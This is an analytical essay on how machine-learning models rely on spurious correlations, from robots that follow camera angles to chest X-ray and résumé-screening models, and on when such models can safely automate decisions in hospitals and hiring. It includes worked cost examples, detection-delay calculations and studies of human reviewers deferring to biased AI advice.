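A shortcut can make a robot carry out the wrong task. Vision-language-action models are vision-language models further trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of these models on two simulated tasks that involved picking up a bowl. During training, each task always had its own camera angle, so a model could identify the task from either the instruction or the angle. The researchers then swapped the angles for the test.

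| Model | Completed the instructed task | Attempted the task that matched the camera angle | Completed the instructed task after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% | 45% | 64% |
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% |

With the familiar angles, π0 had completed 70 percent of its tasks. SmolVLA, which is much smaller, never followed the angle, but it still failed 90 percent of the time with unfamiliar combinations. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language component with a Qwen model that scored higher on general benchmarks, the robot often followed the angle. Neither a model's size nor its general ability predicted whether it would avoid this shortcut.

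To see where the two signals competed, Gerigk and colleagues compared a model's internal state in a swapped case with its states in the two familiar ones:

m = (distance to the instructed task's state − distance to the cued task's state) / (distance between those two states)

A positive m means the model is closer to following the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, m closely tracked how often the robot took the shortcut. Images moved the state towards the cue in the early layers. In later layers, the instruction moved it back in SmolVLA, but only weakly in π0.

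The remedy in the last column trains the visual part of the model to make it harder for a classifier to identify the task from the images. The images then become an unstable clue, so the model can learn more easily from the instruction. The remedy worked poorly for π0.5, whose success with familiar angles fell from 66 to 45 percent. It also needs task labels, and the researchers set its strength by checking performance on swapped cases. A developer who had not noticed the cue would not have those cases.

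In a test on a real robot, a purple cup and a blue towel always accompanied the instruction to place the cup on the left. When this link no longer held, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cup and towel every time. After the remedy, it followed the instruction every time, though this result comes from a single trained model.

### Newer models on the same tests

The case that larger models escape the problem would be strongest if each generation scored higher than the last on the same test. We can make that comparison on three benchmarks using Asadi and colleagues' counts. Guessing would score 20 percent on the first two and 25 percent on the third.

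| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with images |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| Medical exams | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| Academic subjects | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

The newer model scored lower without images and higher with them on all three benchmarks, so more of its accuracy came from the images. By these counts, the images accounted for more than half of Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the first two benchmarks, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images exceeded what the images added. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes produced more mirages than older ones.

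Results on Yang and colleagues' generated pictures are also mixed. GPT-4o-mini scored 50 points lower on them than on ordinary questions, and the newer o4-mini scored 31 points lower. The larger GPT-4o and o3 both had gaps of about 35 points. GPT-4o had helped select the pictures, which should have made its gap look larger, so o3 shows no clear improvement over GPT-4o. Among Llama models of the same generation, the 90-billion-parameter model did worse than the 11-billion-parameter model.

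All the general-purpose models in these two comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and systems released in late 2026 may do better. Gains are most likely for cues that vary widely in the training data, such as umbrellas shown in different weather. They are less certain when a developer adapts a broadly trained model to a narrow dataset, as in the robot and sentence experiments, because the adaptation can introduce a correlation absent from the earlier data.

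A hospital can inexpensively test any vision-language model, even one it cannot retrain, by removing the scan or substituting another patient's and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis stays the same across many cases, the model is probably relying on the text. This test would miss a model that recognizes collapsed lungs by the chest drain, because the drain disappears with the scan.

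## The argument that this limits automation

Broad training makes some shortcuts less likely, but a hospital or an employer still has to decide whether to let a model make decisions without a person. The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. The model relies on features whose relation to the answer can change.
2. While the model is in use, some of those relations will change.
3. The model gives no warning when they do.
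4. A person doing the same job would notice the change or cope with it better.
5. The resulting losses exceed what automation saves.

If all five premises hold for a decision, automating it costs more than it saves, but this conclusion doesn't follow if any of them fails. The argument applies to single decisions, not whole jobs, so it could hold for choosing a cancer drug but not for setting aside normal X-rays.

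### How often the relations change

The pneumonia, COVID-19 and résumé models all relied on features whose relation to the outcome can change, and general-purpose models still do to some extent. This does no harm until one of those relations changes.

CSET expects the most trouble where people gain by defeating a model and where habits change suddenly. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost $136 billion and recovered three minutes later. Software contributed to the drop by rating the post as reliable, because the account's earlier posts had rarely been wrong.

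Applicants also gain by misleading a model, as the cover letters on Freelancer.com showed, and employers' needs change. Eastwood's *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity* gives the example of firms that may have cared more in 2020 about whether someone could work well from home. Patients have little reason to alter their X-rays, but scanners, treatments and diseases still change.

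Automation can itself break the correlation a model relies on. Sending asthma patients home would have removed the care that made them look safe. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that many automated decision systems are built to solve prediction problems, although using them changes how decisions are made and therefore what happens to people.

A model can fit a place badly from the first day it is used there. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to detain before trial. Its builders used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The detention thresholds there are badly wrong, and courts detain too many people. This difference in how common the outcome is,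 called label shift, can do damage even if every feature is stable.

The best objection to this argument is that many relations last for years and small changes often don't matter. In Li's two-feature model, the shortcut still outperforms the stable rule if the spurious correlation weakens only slightly. Nobody seems to have measured how often serious breaks happen in hospitals or hiring. Even if a model has gone ten years without a break, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same calculation as for ten hospitals that all pass a test.

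### Confidence scores and abstention

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and a low probability could serve as a warning. Suppose someone fits a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights to plenty of data from Li's training source. The model gives its answer a probability of about 97 percent when the two features agree and 72 percent when they disagree. The table shows what happens if ρ then falls from 0.80 to −0.30.

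| | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 35% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 83% |
| Cases in which the features disagree | 28% | 58% |
| Accuracy when the features agree | 97% | 65% |

Accuracy drops by 55 points, but average confidence drops by only 7. The confidence scores were exactly right for the training source, and they still reflect that source.

An abstention rule passes uncertain cases to a person. If the rule passes on every case below 80 percent confidence, the person gets all the cases in which the features disagree. After the reversal, the model decides only 42 percent of cases, so it makes fewer errors than it would without the rule. But it reports 97 percent confidence in each of these decisions, and 35 percent of them are wrong.

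The share of declined cases is a much better warning than the confidence scores. It rises from 28 to 58 percent, whereas chance would typically move it by four or five points in a sample of 100. Anyone tracking it would notice the change almost at once, without knowing any of the right answers.

This works because the reversal changes how often the two features occur together. But real inputs have thousands of features, and many harmless changes, such as a new scanner, would also set off an alarm. If the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, counting declined cases won't detect it.

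Abstention is already part of at least one medical product. Oxipit's ChestLink, which has a European CE mark, identifies normal chest X-rays and leaves the others to radiologists. Healthcare in Europe reports its precision as 99.9 percent, so about 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it labels normal is abnormal. Precision depends on how many patients are healthy, so it could be lower at a hospital with sicker patients.

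### Checking outcomes and retraining

Comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes catches changes that confidence scores miss, but the outcomes may not be known for a long time. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days. But COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend, predicts re-arrest within two years as one of its targets, and some versions of a program for identifying likely college dropouts predict graduation within four years, as Wang and colleagues report. A model with a target like that could start failing long before the outcomes made it obvious.

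When an expert can work out the right answer immediately, checking a sample of cases shortens the wait to detect a break. Suppose an expert checks 1 percent of cases, and an alarm goes off if the model got fewer than 14 of a batch of 20 right. If the model is 90 percent accurate, only about 1 batch in 400 sets off a false alarm. If its accuracy falls to 35 percent, only about 1 batch in 650 fails to set off the alarm. A batch of 20 checks corresponds to 2,000 cases, so the expert would almost certainly catch a drop that severe within that many cases.

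No expert can do this for rejected job applicants, but an employer could hire a few of those applicants, at some cost, to find out how they perform.

Retraining repairs a model once enough new outcomes are available. CSET thinks machine learning works best where data arrive continuously and no single decision has high stakes, as in speech recognition and translation. A slightly outdated translation program does little harm before its next update. But a model retrained on a few years of pooled records can adapt slowly, because cases from after the break are at first a small share of those records.

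It is therefore roughly true that a model gives no warning, but the people who run it can often get one in other ways. How soon they get it depends mostly on how long it takes to learn the true outcomes.

### Whether a person would do better

People sometimes notice that a correlation has changed or is about to change, as doctors in Pittsburgh did with asthma and employers on Freelancer.com did with tailored cover letters.

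People also use shortcuts. In a field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent applications under different names to 108 of the largest American companies and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a similar test of 14 language models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had a gap of 2.1 points in the same direction. All the models released from July 2024 onwards had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. A name is not evidence of an applicant's qualifications, so none of these gaps was justified.

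Irrelevant options can sway recruiters too. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) describes the attraction effect, in which adding a candidate nobody should choose makes a similar but better one more popular. Researchers have found this effect in recruiters' decisions and in many other settings. Li, Raymond and Bergman found that a fitted model can pick applicants better than recruiters do when conditions stay the same.

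One advantage of people is that they make different errors, so an applicant rejected because of one recruiter's prejudice may get through with the next. If a hundred employers use the same model, it can reject the same applicant at all of them for the same bad reason. A break in one correlation that the model relies on would also affect all the employers at once.

### People who review a faulty model

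A common compromise is to let the model recommend and a person decide. Experiments testing whether this preserves the person's advantage have had discouraging results so far.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be a cause. Two cases came with no AI prediction, as a baseline. Three came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

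Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe several biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw a heat map with each prediction. For the biased models, the heat map could highlight features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an old patient's low bone density.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with the 73.0% baseline |
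|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error ran from −2.7 to +7.2 points. Clinicians could in principle have seen from the heat maps that the model was relying on bones, but apparently most of them did not draw the right conclusion.

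These figures also suggest roughly how reliable a model must be. Without heat maps, a good prediction raises diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 points and a biased one lowers it by 11.3, so assistance improves diagnosis on average only if fewer than about 20 percent of the predictions are biased. With heat maps, the limit is about 33 percent. The experiment used written cases, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn that something was wrong. Clinicians who worked with the same model for months might notice the problem, or they might trust the model more.

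Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a similar test on résumé screening. They had 528 people choose among applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose applicants of each race at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured applicants up to 90 percent of the time. Tri-Cities Business News reports that people followed a moderate bias whichever race it favoured, and that when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

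The résumés were similar in quality, so reviewers lost little by following the AI. They might have resisted more if it had recommended someone plainly unqualified. But résumé screeners often have to choose between applicants who look about equally good, and in those cases the reviewers added almost no protection.

Reviewers can change how they judge even when their accuracy stays the same. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a design that recommended an answer with one that helped people weigh the evidence for competing hypotheses. They used signal detection theory, which measures separately how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they require before deciding. Overall performance was identical, but people who got recommendations required less evidence, which changed the kinds of error they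 made. This effect was as strong in experts as in novices.

The premise about people is therefore more plausible for someone who does the whole job than for someone who only approves a model's answers. A hospital that keeps a doctor just to confirm predictions may pay for the doctor and still suffer most of the harm when a spurious correlation breaks.

### What a break costs

In an invented example, automating a decision saves $5 on each of 100,000 cases a year, or $500,000. The model and the person it replaces are both 90 percent accurate, and every error costs $500. Each year there is a 30 percent chance that a correlation breaks and cuts the model's accuracy to 35 percent.

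After the break, the model makes 55 more errors per 100 cases than the person would have, which costs an extra $275 per case. If k is the number of cases the model decides before somebody notices and repairs it, then

expected yearly loss = 0.30 × k × $275

| Cases before detection | Time that takes | Expected yearly loss | Savings minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 week | $165,000 | +$335,000 |
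| 6,061 | 3 weeks | $500,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | $825,000 | −$325,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 months | $4,125,000 | −$3,625,000 |

The same model goes from a good investment to a bad one if somebody takes five weeks to catch the break instead of one. Checking the 1 percent sample described above would reveal the break after about 2,000 cases. The 1,000 expert checks needed each year would cost $50,000 at $50 each and reduce the expected loss by $660,000 compared with waiting for 10,000 cases.

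Mild breaks can be as expensive as severe ones because they take longer to detect. If accuracy falls only to 85 percent, the extra cost is $25 per case. But telling 85 percent from 90 percent takes about 250 checks, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the problem. At 1 percent sampling, that requires 25,000 cases, and the loss reaches $625,000, compared with $550,000 for the severe break before detection.

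Detection delay determines whether automation saves money here partly because the model and the person are equally accurate before the break. If the model were normally 93 percent accurate, it would save another $15 per case by avoiding errors, and automation would save about $1.1 million a year on net even with a delay of 10,000 cases. If the break also lowered the person's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent, the break-even delay would rise from 6,061 cases to about 9,500.

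The losses are also uneven, which an average over many years doesn't show. With a delay of 10,000 cases, there is no loss in most years and a loss of $2.75 million in about three in ten. A small clinic might reasonably refuse that risk even if the model were better on average.

### Acemoglu on tasks without clear feedback

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity in the United States by about 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably affect, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent.

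Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53 percent because the studies behind it mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn. An easy task, such as boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. A hard task, such as diagnosing and treating a persistent cough, depends on many circumstances and has no objective measure of success to learn from. He expected AI to learn hard tasks mainly by imitating people, and so to do them little better than people do.

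His argument does not require any correlation to break. But a break is also hard to detect when a task has no clear outcome, so k in the cost example is likely to be large for the tasks he calls hard.

Results since then give mixed support to Acemoglu's argument. Microsoft's diagnostic system outscored physicians on very hard cases, which it would not have done by imitating the average doctor, but those cases had known answers to mark it against. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he left AI's effect on science out of his calculation because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts against that forecast, but it fits his distinction between easy and hard tasks rather well, because a computer can check a proof immediately.

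### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for different reasons. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They presume any such system is illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven flaws.

One of the flaws is distribution shift. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a court may set high bail because it expects someone to reoffend, which makes reoffending more likely. The measured target may also differ from what the decision-maker cares about, as when a health program uses medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The remaining flaws are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that accuracy differs between groups, that people find decisions hard to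 contest, and that they change their behaviour to suit the system. For example, a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own kidneys.

The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, identified 47 systems of this kind, and examined eight in detail, including the hiring platform HireVue. They found evidence of the flaws in all eight. Because they chose particularly influential systems, their findings show that the flaws are common among prominent systems, but not how common they are in general.

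They also say the flaws are hard to fix by technical means, but the evidence on this has changed. One of their examples, Epic's first sepsis model, had an AUC of 0.63 in a 2021 study, although Epic had claimed at least 0.76. The second version did considerably better, probably in part because local training reduced the distribution shift.

The Dutch government wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud using an algorithm it adopted in 2013, and many ended up with large debts and no means of redress. A proper appeals process affects the cost calculation in two ways. It costs money, which reduces the savings from automation, but it can also shorten the detection delay, because people often know at once that a decision about them rests on a mistake.

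This argument does not depend on people predicting better than models. A court could find that its judges predict reoffending no better than a model and still think it wrong to detain someone because of a prediction. The abstract of the 2024 journal version of *Against Predictive Optimization* puts the thesis somewhat differently, as a set of normative concerns that make predictive optimization fail "on its own terms", meaning by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. By those standards, a comparison with people does matter, because a flawed model can still be fairer or more accurate than the judges or recruiters it replaces.

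### What hospitals have automated

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology. It also cited a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

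Very few of these products work without a doctor. The best known, besides ChestLink, is LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and either refers the patient or recommends another test in a year. Both make a narrow decision and send difficult cases to a person.

Breast screening has gone further than most of radiology in using AI. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do and found 29 percent more cancers, with no increase in false alarms. Radiologists still read the images, so the trial supports sharing the work but does not test full automation. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial, now under way with 700,000 women, of whether software can replace the second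 of the two people who read each mammogram. Because it covers 30 sites, it should show much more about differences between scanners and patients than a trial at one or two sites would.

Several things other than unreliable correlations hold automation back:

- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, Fortune reports.
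- **Liability.** In the United States the radiologist who approves an AI finding is responsible for it, according to Medical Brief. Nobody knows who would be responsible if no radiologist did.
- **Other duties.** Radiologists also advise colleagues, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and Fortune (2026) suggests that they spend more time on these when software speeds up the reading.
- **Demand.** An ageing population needs more scans.

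Demand and other duties explain why hospitals still employ so many radiologists, but not why software seldom reads a scan alone. Possible reasons for that are law, payment and unreliability. The law firm Reed Smith cites a shortage of well-labelled examples for some types of scan and some groups of patients, and the reluctance of insurers and regulators to let software report on its own. AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* attributes the gap between early tests and clinical results to variation in imaging methods and patients.

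Some hospital managers think the law is the main obstacle to automation. The head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest US public hospital system, said it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). ChestLink partly supports his view, since this autonomous chest X-ray product is allowed in Europe but had not reached the American market. But even in Europe it reports only on normal X-rays. That could be due to the limits of the software or the caution of regulators, and the two are hard to separate because regulators are cautious partly because models have failed at new hospitals.

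### What employers have automated

Recruitment has fewer legal barriers, and AI has spread quickly. Surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management found that 26 percent of US organizations used AI for any personnel task in 2024 and 43 percent did in 2025, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). Stoller (2026), in *Robots screening robots*, says nearly 90 percent of companies use it to screen candidates. The surveys probably asked different companies different questions, so the gap is not a reliable measure of one year's growth.

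Employers generally say that people still make the decisions. The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* guidelines, for example, let AI summarize résumés but require people to lead every review and hiring decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a 2025 field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, AI conducted job interviews, but recruiters did the evaluation and hiring. *Better Together* (2025) reports two other experiments in which finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed their final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé.

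How much these reviewers decide is in dispute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says companies that use its screening software had rejected him 80 to 100 times. Another plaintiff says she was told in some rejections that she lacked a minimum requirement she in fact met. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies the claims and says its customers control their own hiring. *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case in June 2026. One surviving claim is that the software filters people out by indirect signs such as gaps in employment history, which can result from illness. The court has not yet decided whether the software does this.

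AI has spread fastest in résumé screening, although the argument from broken correlations implies that screening should be less automated than radiology. Applicants adapt to whatever employers reward, and employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so a model could keep relying on a broken correlation for years. One reason AI has spread anyway is the volume of applications. Stoller reports that more than half of candidates now use AI to apply, and recruiters cannot keep up.

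Another likely reason is that employers don't pay for most of the errors. Suppose that in the cost example only $50 of each $500 falls on the employer and the rejected applicants bear the other $450. With a delay of 10,000 cases, the employer's expected loss is $82,500 a year against savings of $500,000, so automating looks like an easy choice, even though the total loss is still $825,000. A missed cancer, by contrast, can lead to a lawsuit against the hospital. If Mobley and the other plaintiffs win, employers and their suppliers would also have to bear more of the cost of wrongful rejections.
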